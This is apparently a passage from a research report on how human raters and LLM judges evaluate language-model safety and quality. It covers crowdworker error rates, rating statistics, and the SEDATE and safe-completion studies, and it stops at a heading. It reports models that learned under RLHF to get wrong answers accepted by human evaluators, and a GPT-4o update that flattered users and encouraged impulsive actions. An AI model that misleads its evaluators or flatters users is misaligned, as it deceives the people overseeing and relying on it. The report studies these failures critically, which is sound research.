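Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on what readers think of it. An answer that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine is just as dangerous if ten raters find it clear and helpful. Safety covers harms like this one, but also harms that depend on readers, such as insults, which are offensive largely because of how people take them.

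| Property | What settles it | How a rater can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Suitable readers' responses | Haste, unfamiliar dialect |
| Creativity | Readers' responses and what already exists | Not recognising a copy |
| Offensiveness | Largely the responses of the people concerned | Not knowing how they would take it |
| Truth | The facts | Trusting a confident tone |
| Hidden harm | What happens when someone acts on the answer | Not knowing the subject |

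The average fluency rating from enough suitable readers is close to what researchers want to measure, but human ratings are only a fallible measure of truth and hidden harm. On those two questions, human raters have a sensitivity and a specificity, as LLM judges do, and researchers need to estimate both against something more trustworthy, such as an answer key or a specialist with time to check.

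### Errors that a confident tone hides

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects raters. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

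| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' rates hold for the full set, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers written without an instruction about tone and less than a tenth of the faulty authoritative ones.

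The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so the real error rates of cautious and authoritative answers may differ less than they do in the table. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' shortfall on authoritative answers is too large to be due to chance.

Working conditions probably explain some of the crowdworkers' poor performance. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but were paid £0.60 for two answers. Since the median pay came to over £13 an hour, a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. With more time, the same people might have done much better.

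In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked what lowers an overall quality rating. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting the request did. A safety method that replaced needless refusals with confident falsehoods could therefore improve a model's human ratings. The experiment couldn't show how raters weigh harmfulness, because fewer than 1% of the texts were harmful.

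Mistakes about facts don't show that people misreport fluency, but the study's attention checks raise a problem for any rating form. In these checks, one of the two answers belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time, but they also tended to mark it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although being off topic doesn't make an answer either of these. A bad impression on one question seems to have affected their ratings on the others, so a rater who dislikes an answer's content might also mark down its fluency.

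All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar weakness, in that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, but it used only a few specialised prompts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. Neither study repeats the experiment of changing only the instructed tone, so the size of the effect for current models is unknown.

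### What untrained readers notice

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers to read five short texts each and decide whether a person or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the much larger GPT-3.

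This result is weaker evidence against human evaluation than it may seem. If GPT-3's short texts read as well as the human ones, then readers' inability to tell them apart accurately reflected the texts' equal quality.

The disagreement between readers is more damaging. Clark and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-3's texts, alpha was between 0.00 and 0.05, so one reader's verdict on a text was almost no help in predicting another's. Readers also gave contradictory reasons, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar and style, and 25% concerned meaning, although modern models are more likely to make mistakes in meaning than in form.

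Brief training helped a little. With another 1,170 crowdworkers, Clark and colleagues tried extra instructions, practice texts with the answers explained, and practice with a human and a machine text side by side. The practice texts with explained answers worked best, raising accuracy to 55% and doubling the share of workers' reasons that concerned meaning. Agreement among workers remained very low, at 0.11 or less.

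According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, some studies needed English teachers or trained evaluators working in person to tell machine text from human text. The study with teachers, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), found that crowdworkers rated GPT-2's stories and human stories about equally when they saw them separately, while teachers rated the human stories higher. The crowdworkers' judgements improved when they saw both kinds together. The premise that suitable readers can report reliably therefore seems defensible, but only if we exclude many of the people researchers usually hire.

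GPT-2 and GPT-3 are very old models, and no one seems to have directly repeated the work with current ones. The closest study is the 2026 story study by Tutone and colleagues, but its readers rated the stories without guessing who wrote them. Teachers who could spot GPT-2's writing might fail to spot that of 2026 models, and again, they could still be good judges of prose.

Crowdworkers hired for their own judgement may use a language model instead. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and estimated from the text and keystroke records that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved the rate. Workers may see less reason to use a chatbot to give a score from 1 to 5 than to write a summary, but a score also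 leaves no text in which to detect its use. If many raters did use one, their ratings would agree with an LLM judge because both came from language models, and the agreement would not show that the judge matches human judgement.

### When optimisation reaches the raters

A reward model learns from human choices, so it also learns what misleads people. Training a language model against it could therefore produce answers that both human raters and the reward model rate too highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

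In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. In the other task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed the two easiest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

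The raters saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Each version of a model answered 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
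|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after RLHF, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the raters' accuracy after RLHF was below chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, because the freelancers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

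Adding raters wouldn't fix this. If each rater has an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of five raters accepts it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2% of the time. But if the chance is 65%, as in the first row, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, with a majority of five accepting the answer 76% of the time and a majority of 25 accepting it 94% of the time.

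However, nobody could check an argument properly in the three minutes allowed, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The result shows what happens when hurried people judge answers that they can't verify. The programming result is harder to dismiss. The students could run the code, but after RLHF some wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote. The programs had also become less readable, which made the students rely more on tests.

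In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments and dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these misleading answers. They found that the software cut the passages so short during training that they usually lacked the information needed to answer the questions. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and rated 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

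Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept Llama 3.1 and their other changes, accuracy improved little, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

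Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that many developers shorten texts to save computation and that human supervisors often have no time to check a long source. The second point is fair, but when shortening a text removes the evidence, the model can learn little except how to sound right. The original paper also presented the experiment as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

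The critique greatly weakens the claim that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead people, but it does not affect the evidence that the raters accepted wrong answers. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a method's errors will be as visible after optimisation as before. No one yet knows whether current models mislead careful raters in this way, because the only attempt to repeat the training used a model from 2024 and no human raters.

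### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A product launch in April 2025 provides evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each kind of evidence had suggested before the release.

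The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests run before release, generally looked good. They covered areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Users seemed to like the update, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

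Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over the testers' vague unease, and now says this was the wrong decision.

Users' approval was misleading partly because it had also shaped the update. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. The test users probably liked agreement as much as the users whose ratings went into training, so their ratings were no more independent a check than a second reward model that shares the first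 one's errors.

The timing of the feedback made this worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up immediately and discover its flaws months later.

The episode favours careful human inspection over raw user approval, but it is weak evidence of how well inspection works. OpenAI wrote the account itself, with hindsight, and did not report how often expert testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so their false alarm rate is unknown. User feedback also helped expose the problem after the launch, when OpenAI monitored feedback and other signals for two days. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B results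 are good.

### When raters disagree

Researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise and keep only the majority's answer. This is reasonable if the question has one right answer. If two people disagree about whether a dose is fatal, at least one is wrong, and more time or better information should lead them to agree. But if they disagree about whether a joke is demeaning, both may be accurately reporting their reactions to it.

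Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) created the DICES dataset to study such differences in judgements of chatbot safety. In one part, 123 people in the United States, recruited to balance gender, age and ethnic background, each rated the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The other part has 990 conversations, each with dozens of ratings from people in the United States and India. Most safety studies have three to five ratings per text, too few to tell a careless rater from a group with a different view.

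Having so many ratings makes it easier to distinguish real differences between groups from chance. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups rate a conversation, and 60% of the first group find it unsafe but only 20% of the second. If the groups held the same view, a gap this large would be extremely unlikely. With only three raters per group, a split of two unsafe ratings in one group and one in the other could easily be chance. The design also helps to identify careless raters, because someone who answers at random will often disagree with every group across the full set of conversations.

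A majority vote can hide consistent disagreement from a minority. Suppose 80% of a panel comes from a group in which 10% of people find a reply unsafe, and the rest from a group in which 70% do. Then 22% of raters call the reply unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". A reward model trained on that label learns nothing about the objection, and a judge can match the label while disagreeing with most of the smaller group. Reporting the share of raters who object, overall and by group, preserves this information.

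Some disagreements between raters come from mistakes or uneven effort rather than different values. Hosking and colleagues found the lowest agreement for factual errors and the highest for refusals, at 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Refusals are obvious, but checking a fact takes work that only some raters do. Asking the same people again later can help separate mistakes from opinions, because random mistakes should change from one occasion to the next while settled opinions stay the same. Consistency doesn't prove an opinion correct, however, since a rater can hold a false belief for years.

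### Judges that match a single rater

LLM judges are the best reason to doubt that researchers always need human raters. On some tasks, an LLM judge agrees with a panel of people at least as well as one of the panel's own members does. A person's rating combines what most readers would think with personal taste and lapses of attention, so a judge that captures only the first part can agree with the panel more closely than any one person does.

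A judge that outperforms one human rater may still be a poor substitute for a panel. Suppose two people's ratings of the same texts correlate at 0.3. One person's ratings would then correlate at about 0.55 with the average of a very large panel, compared with 0.68 for the average of two people's ratings and 0.83 for the average of five. A judge whose ratings correlate at 0.60 with the large panel's average would therefore do better than one person but worse than the average of two.

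The most extensive comparison is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) present in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They collected 20 datasets of human annotations and had 11 language models make the same judgements. Agreement varied widely across models, tasks and the properties being rated. The models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, and better on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both patterns suggest that model judges are less reliable for evaluating safety tuning, where all the texts are machine-written and the hardest questions call for expertise. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each use. The models they tested are now old, so the individual scores probably understate what current judges can do.

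*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this recommendation into a statistical procedure. At least three people and the LLM judge annotate the same modest sample of texts. The researchers then set aside one of the human annotators and compare that person with the judge on each text. Whichever of the two agrees better with the remaining human annotators wins that text, and both win if they tie.

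Suppose the judge and Anna tie on 70 of 100 texts, the judge does better on 14 and Anna does better on 16. The judge then wins or ties on 84% of the texts and Anna on 86%. The judge doesn't have to beat Anna, because an LLM is faster and cheaper. The test only requires evidence that the judge's rate is less than a fixed allowance, ε, below hers. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points. With an allowance of 10 points, the observed shortfall of 2 points is about 1.5 standard errors inside the limit, which isn't enough to pass at the 5% level. With an allowance of 20 points, it is 3.3 standard errors inside, and the judge passes easily.

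The researchers repeat this test for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. They accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the annotators. In experiments with six language models, four prompting methods and ten datasets, some with images, the judges could replace people in some cases. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

The choice of ε can decide the result, as the example shows, and the suggested values are debatable. Calderon and colleagues propose 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, because replacing expert labels saves more money. But this allows a judge the larger shortfall where human judgement is most valuable. For a rare and serious harm, a researcher should probably choose a much smaller ε and collect more labels.

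The original test also requires the same people to annotate every text, which isn't the case in many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human annotations for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how well the panel agrees with and without the replacement. The judge passes if it lowers agreement by less than a margin fixed in advance. About 100 texts are often enough. On real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task. An automatic score can therefore sometimes stand in for human readers, but a researcher who hasn't run such a test has roughly even odds of relying on a judge that would fail it.

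Both tests measure how closely a judge matches human annotators, so they work much better for fluency and offensiveness than for truth. If confident but wrong answers fool all the annotators, a judge that is fooled in the same way passes, while one that spots the errors may fail. Using an answer key, or annotators who can find the errors themselves, would solve this.

A pass also applies only to texts like those in the sample, so a pass on ordinary chatbot text wouldn't cover GPT-4.1's grades for AdaSearch. Quamar and colleagues could have tested GPT-4.1 on the right texts by having three people each compare 100 pairs of AdaSearch and best-of-30 answers. At a minute a pair, that would take about five hours of work in total.

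## What a human evaluation study would need to show

If three people compared 100 pairs of answers, Quamar and colleagues could learn whether GPT-4.1 grades AdaSearch's outputs roughly as people do. They would need separate evidence to show that those outputs are safer than the alternatives, and more evidence again to show that they are equally well written.

### Three claims that need different studies

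A study must show superiority to establish that a tuned model is safer than its base model, which means people must find less harm in the tuned model's answers by more than chance would explain. A claim that the tuned model is no less fluent or creative needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the model is worse by less than a margin fixed in advance. Showing that an automatic score can replace raters in future requires comparing the score with human judgement on optimised outputs from many systems.

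Researchers often support the second claim by reporting no significant difference in fluency, but that isn't enough to establish it. Suppose 45 of 100 readers prefer the tuned model's writing and 55 prefer the base model's. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.37), but the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the tuned model runs from about 35% to 55%, so the tuned model could be much worse.

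A small study can easily miss a real difference between two systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) considers a case where 65% of all people prefer the second of two systems. A study of 25 people would detect this preference only about 30% of the time, and would otherwise find "no significant difference".

In a non-inferiority test, researchers first decide how large a drop in quality they would accept. They might require the tuned model's writing to win at least 45% of comparisons, where 50% means equal quality. The model then passes if the whole confidence interval for its win rate lies above 45%.

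| 95% interval for preference for the tuned model | Better than the base model? | No worse, within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 52% to 59% | Yes | Yes |
| 46% to 53% | Not shown | Yes |
| 46% to 49% | No, slightly worse | Yes |
| 40% to 54% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 36% to 44% | No, worse | No |

Careless raters make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If readers prefer the tuned model only 40% of the time, but half of the raters click at random, the measured preference is 45%. A study therefore needs a control, such as a deliberately damaged version of the base model's answers. If raters don't notice the damage, their failure to see a difference between the two models is weak evidence that the tuned model is no worse.

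For the third claim, the number of systems matters more than the number of texts. Suppose a reward model and a human panel rank five systems identically except for swapping two adjacent ones. The rank correlation is high, at 0.9, but five of the 120 possible orders agree with the panel at least this well, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.08. With four systems, even perfect agreement gives a p-value of about 0.08. With ten, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to reach the 5% level.

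The study also has to include systems that developers optimised for the score. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes a series of summarisation contests in which developers tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, while human ratings of the systems hardly improved. Testing only systems that had not been tuned for ROUGE would not have revealed this gap. The study should check whether people like the optimised systems as much as their scores predict.

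### How many texts and how many raters

If a share p of readers prefer the tuned model, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Detecting a 55% preference for one model over another takes about 783 pairs of responses, while a 60% preference takes about 194 and a 65% preference about 85. The non-inferiority test, which checks that the preference rate for a model is above 45%, takes about 780 pairs if the two models are equally good.

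These figures assume that every pair is independent, which is rarely true. If researchers take five pairs of answers from each of 157 prompts, they have 785 pairs, but verdicts on the same prompt tend to be similar, so a pair from a new prompt adds more information than another pair from an old one. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 357 independent pairs.

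Raters are a second source of variation. Suppose they differ in how often they favour the tuned model, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A study with three raters then has a standard error of nearly 6 points from this source alone, however many texts they read. With 60 raters, it falls to 1.3 points.

Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the average difference between systems while allowing each text and each rater to depart from it. To plan such a study, they suggest that researchers assume a true difference and an amount of variation between texts and raters, simulate thousands of datasets, and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets that show a significant difference in the right direction. The assumptions can come from a pilot study, and researchers should try a range of them.

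Card and colleagues also surveyed 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a language processing conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and 57% used three ratings per text. Simulations based on several large sets of ratings suggest that, when raters and texts vary by a typical amount, three raters and 100 texts are too few to detect a true difference smaller than 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when raters and texts vary little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 texts takes at least ten ratings per text.

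Statistically significant results from small studies are also misleading. With 25 readers, at least 18 (72%) have to prefer a system for the result to be significant. If the true preference is 65%, every significant result in the system's favour exaggerates that preference.

Later surveys suggest that few researchers guard against these problems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* collects figures showing that 23% of papers on text generation report a significance analysis and 13% state their hypotheses. Most papers that use rating scales also treat the steps as equal, so a move from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 4 to 5, which can further lower statistical power. These surveys are several years old, and current practice may be better.

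### A design for a tuned model and its base

A study of safety tuning needs at least four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Main questions | Suitable raters | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Could this answer cause harm, and how serious would it be? | Specialists for technical harm, members of the groups concerned for insults | Superiority |
| Borderline requests | Did the model refuse? If it answered, was the detail safe? | Lay readers for refusals, specialists for detail | Non-inferiority on refusals, superiority on harm |
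| Harmless requests | Which answer reads more naturally? Which is more helpful? | Fluent readers, with an answer key for facts | Non-inferiority |
| Creative requests | Which is more original? Which is better written? | Practised readers, such as writers and teachers | Non-inferiority |

Raters should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Blinding is imperfect if one model has a recognisable way of refusing, so researchers can ask raters at the end to guess which answers came from the tuned model.

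Safety and fluency need different raters, or at least separate sessions, because a bad impression on one question can affect the answer to another. It also makes sense to judge fluency mainly on harmless prompts, because on harmful ones a rater may have to compare well-written instructions for a crime with a stock apology. If a model refuses some harmless prompts, the researchers should report fluency both with and without those prompts, since dropping them could hide the downside of over-refusal.

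The form of the question affects how many ratings the study needs. In a study of news summaries, Chaganty and colleagues found that raters disagreed more on a five-point scale than on a three-point one. They also asked raters to improve each summary by editing it, and measured the amount of editing. Rater noise, relative to the real differences between summaries, was about a third as large for this measure as for ratings of overall quality. Requiring edits also discouraged careless work, though it raised the price of a judgement from about $0.15 to $0.40. In a comparison of two fluent chatbots, the amount of editing might capture clumsy wording well but miss dullness.

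To measure diversity, the study needs several outputs per prompt. Each model could write ten stories for each of 50 creative prompts. Raters would see two stories by the same model for the same prompt and decide whether they share essentially the same idea. Sampling ten of the 45 possible pairs at random for each prompt would give 500 judgements per model. This would produce a repetition rate that readers can understand, and would require far fewer ratings than HUSE. Researchers would still need the quality ratings.

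For fluency, one pair from each of 800 harmless and creative prompts would be enough by the calculation above. With three readers per pair and a minute per judgement, the rating would take 40 hours in total, or 40 minutes for each of 60 people. This design leaves some room for variation between raters, though a simulation should confirm that it is enough.

The researchers should register the main questions, margins, sample size and analysis before collecting ratings. Four questions on four kinds of prompt give 16 possible comparisons. If the models were identical and the comparisons independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The researchers should also register how they will treat ties, refusals and rejected raters, because these choices can change the outcome.

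The study would need to report agreement between raters separately for each question, along with the number of raters and the raw, anonymous ratings. Where raters disagree, breaking the ratings down by group and having raters rate a few items again would help to separate differences of opinion from mistakes.

People who rate harmful answers need a warning before they agree to take part, the right to skip texts or leave without losing pay, and a limit on how much disturbing material they read in a session. Severe material should go only to people who are qualified to judge it and have agreed to read it. An automatic judge can help sort answers by severity, provided people also read some of the answers it labels harmless.

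### Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

Automatic scores can make a human study more precise even if they can't replace it. Chaganty and colleagues use a standard technique called control variates. People rate a random sample of outputs, and the metric scores all of them. If the sample happens to contain outputs with unusually high scores, the researchers adjust the human average downwards:

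estimate = average human rating − α × (average score of the rated outputs − average score of all outputs)

Here α is the increase in human rating that goes with a one-unit increase in the automatic score. Suppose people rate 500 of 10,000 answers, with an average rating of 3.4 out of 5. If the reward scores of those 500 average 0.2 higher than those of all 10,000, and α is 0.5, the estimated average rating for all 10,000 is 3.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.3.

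This correction works even if a search method has exploited the reward model. If the reward model overrates the method's outputs by 2 points on average, it does so in both the rated sample and the full set, so the subtraction cancels the inflation. But people have to rate a random sample from each system, because a correction learned on the base model's answers may not hold for the tuned model's.

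Automatic scores help more when they correlate strongly with the individual human ratings. If the correlation is r, even unlimited automatic scores increase the effective number of human ratings by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between their LLM judge and readers on the creativity of human-written stories. At that correlation, 100 human ratings combined with automatic scores are at most as informative as about 106 human ratings alone. With a correlation of 0.7, the limit rises to about 196.

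Noisy ratings limit r. In the summary study, rater noise in fluency ratings was 1.23 times as large as the real variance between summaries. Even a metric that perfectly matched the average opinion of all possible raters could raise the effective sample size by a factor of only 2.23/1.23, or 1.81. Chaganty and colleagues used older metrics such as ROUGE on summaries and answers to questions, and needed 7% to 13% fewer human ratings. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no other unbiased method using the same metric can be guaranteed to do better.

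Newer language-model judges may not reduce the need for human comparisons much further. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbot answers. If there were no ties and each side won about half the time, that agreement rate implies a correlation of about 0.37, which would increase the effective sample size by at most 16%. A study that needed 783 human comparisons would then need about 680, saving less than two hours of reading.

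Recent work on this idea is usually called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one, and describes a later version that adjusts the weight given to the predictions. Most such methods assume that researchers choose which texts people rate without looking at earlier ratings. A website that keeps choosing pairs of chatbots based on past votes needs methods designed for that kind of selection.

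Choosing which texts people rate can save more effort. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having an LLM judge rate every text and people rate a sample, and gives a formula for how many human and LLM ratings are needed to reach a target statistical power. It recommends more human ratings for the kinds of text where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises starting more simply, by using the scores to organise the human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work. For safety research, that could mean having people read some answers from every level of the reward score, including the highest, where answers that exploit the reward model's errors would collect.

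### SEDATE and its 70 pairs

The safety paper *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the treatment of ties. Its method monitors neurons associated with aggressive text. When their activity passes a threshold, the method weakens them and steers the model towards harmless text. If the activity stays high for too long, the method outputs a fixed refusal.

The automatic results are strong. For example, SEDATE lowered the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe by 50.7 percentage points when the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful English questions. Basu and colleagues added a human study because evasive or broken text can score well on automatic safety measures. Annotators compared that Llama model's answers under SEDATE with its answers under a prompt telling it to be responsible. They saw ten pairs in each of seven languages, in random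 order and without labels, and chose the safer answer and the more coherent one, or declared a tie.

The paper counts ties as wins and reports scores of 76% for safety and 66% for coherence, or 53 and 46 of the 70 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% intervals are about 65% to 84% for safety and 54% to 76% for coherence. These scores should be compared with what two identical systems would score, which is above 50% whenever some pairs are tied. By this method, each would score 75% if they tied on half of the pairs and 67% if they tied on a third.

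Counting each tie as half a win would give a fair comparison, but the paper doesn't report ties separately. On safety, SEDATE's share could be from 38%, if the 53 pairs it didn't lose were all ties, to 76%, if none were, and on coherence it could be from 33% to 66%. These ranges don't include sampling error. SEDATE lost 24 coherence comparisons, so if more than 22 pairs were ties, it lost more often than it won. A standard test would find a significant advantage in coherence only if there were about five ties or fewer.

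The study therefore doesn't establish whether people found SEDATE's answers safer, although the automatic evidence makes this likely. It also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the safety gains don't reduce coherence, which is a non-inferiority claim made without specifying a margin. The results for individual languages are even less informative. In Italian, for example, SEDATE lost six of ten coherence comparisons, which could easily be chance.

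The same paper does report ties separately for its LLM judge. Gemini 3.6 Flash compared about 7,000 pairs of answers from this Llama model and judged 13% to be ties and 18% to be losses for SEDATE. If people had judged the same share to be ties, SEDATE would have won about 44 safety comparisons and lost 17, a clear advantage. But the judge's instructions labeled one answer as the baseline's and the other as SEDATE's, so the automatic comparison wasn't blinded as the human one was.

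Basu and colleagues don't report how many annotators they used or how much the annotators agreed, and the study used no harmless prompts. The method made some models worse at summarising news, apparently because articles about violence activate the same neurons, so harmless prompts would have been useful. Publishing separate counts of wins and ties would settle part of the uncertainty without new ratings.

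### OpenAI's safe-completions study

OpenAI ran a much larger human evaluation of the method it used to train GPT-5 to handle unsafe requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from the one behind SEA, describes the method. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. An unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can.

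The study compared two small models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways as well. The researchers took 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT use, including harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests. Three to five reviewers read each pair of answers, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) and chose the more helpful one.

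| Measure | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2 or 3 for safety | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Ratings of 0 were a third less common for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained one, and half as common for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. The paper excludes ties from its helpfulness figures, which avoids the ambiguity in SEDATE's. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety.

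The differences in average safety are small, 0.06 and 0.13 points on a three-point range, but significant by the paper's test (p < 0.001). That test doesn't account for several people rating the same answers. In the worst case, all five reviewers of each answer would give identical ratings and so count as one, making the standard errors about 2.2 times larger. The smaller difference would then be about 2.2 standard errors from zero and the larger about 3.9, so both would remain significant unless they depended heavily on a few reviewers. The paper doesn't report the total number of reviewers.

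Yuan and colleagues present the human study as a check on their automatic graders and describe the two as consistent. The results do agree in direction. On a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, the graders also rated GPT-5 Thinking safer and more helpful than o3. In the controlled comparison, they rated the safe-completion model more helpful throughout, safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on others. But graders and reviewers would agree in direction on both comparisons by chance one time in four, which is much too often to justify replacing reviewers with graders.

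The paper doesn't report how often graders and reviewers agreed on individual answers, or how often reviewers agreed with one another. Some disagreement would be natural, because the graders applied OpenAI's content policy and the reviewers used their own judgement. The graders found a small decline in the controlled model's safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The paper doesn't break down the human results by intent, so it's unclear whether the reviewers saw this decline too.

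The study gives good evidence that people find these models' answers more helpful than the older models' answers and at least as safe. Its evidence on hidden harm is weaker. The reviewers had a good record on knowledge work but weren't chosen for expertise in weapons or chemistry, and only automatic graders assessed the paper's separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks. The reviewers also didn't rate fluency or creativity, so the study can't show whether safe completions made GPT-5's prose or stories worse.

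### Whether another team would get the same answer

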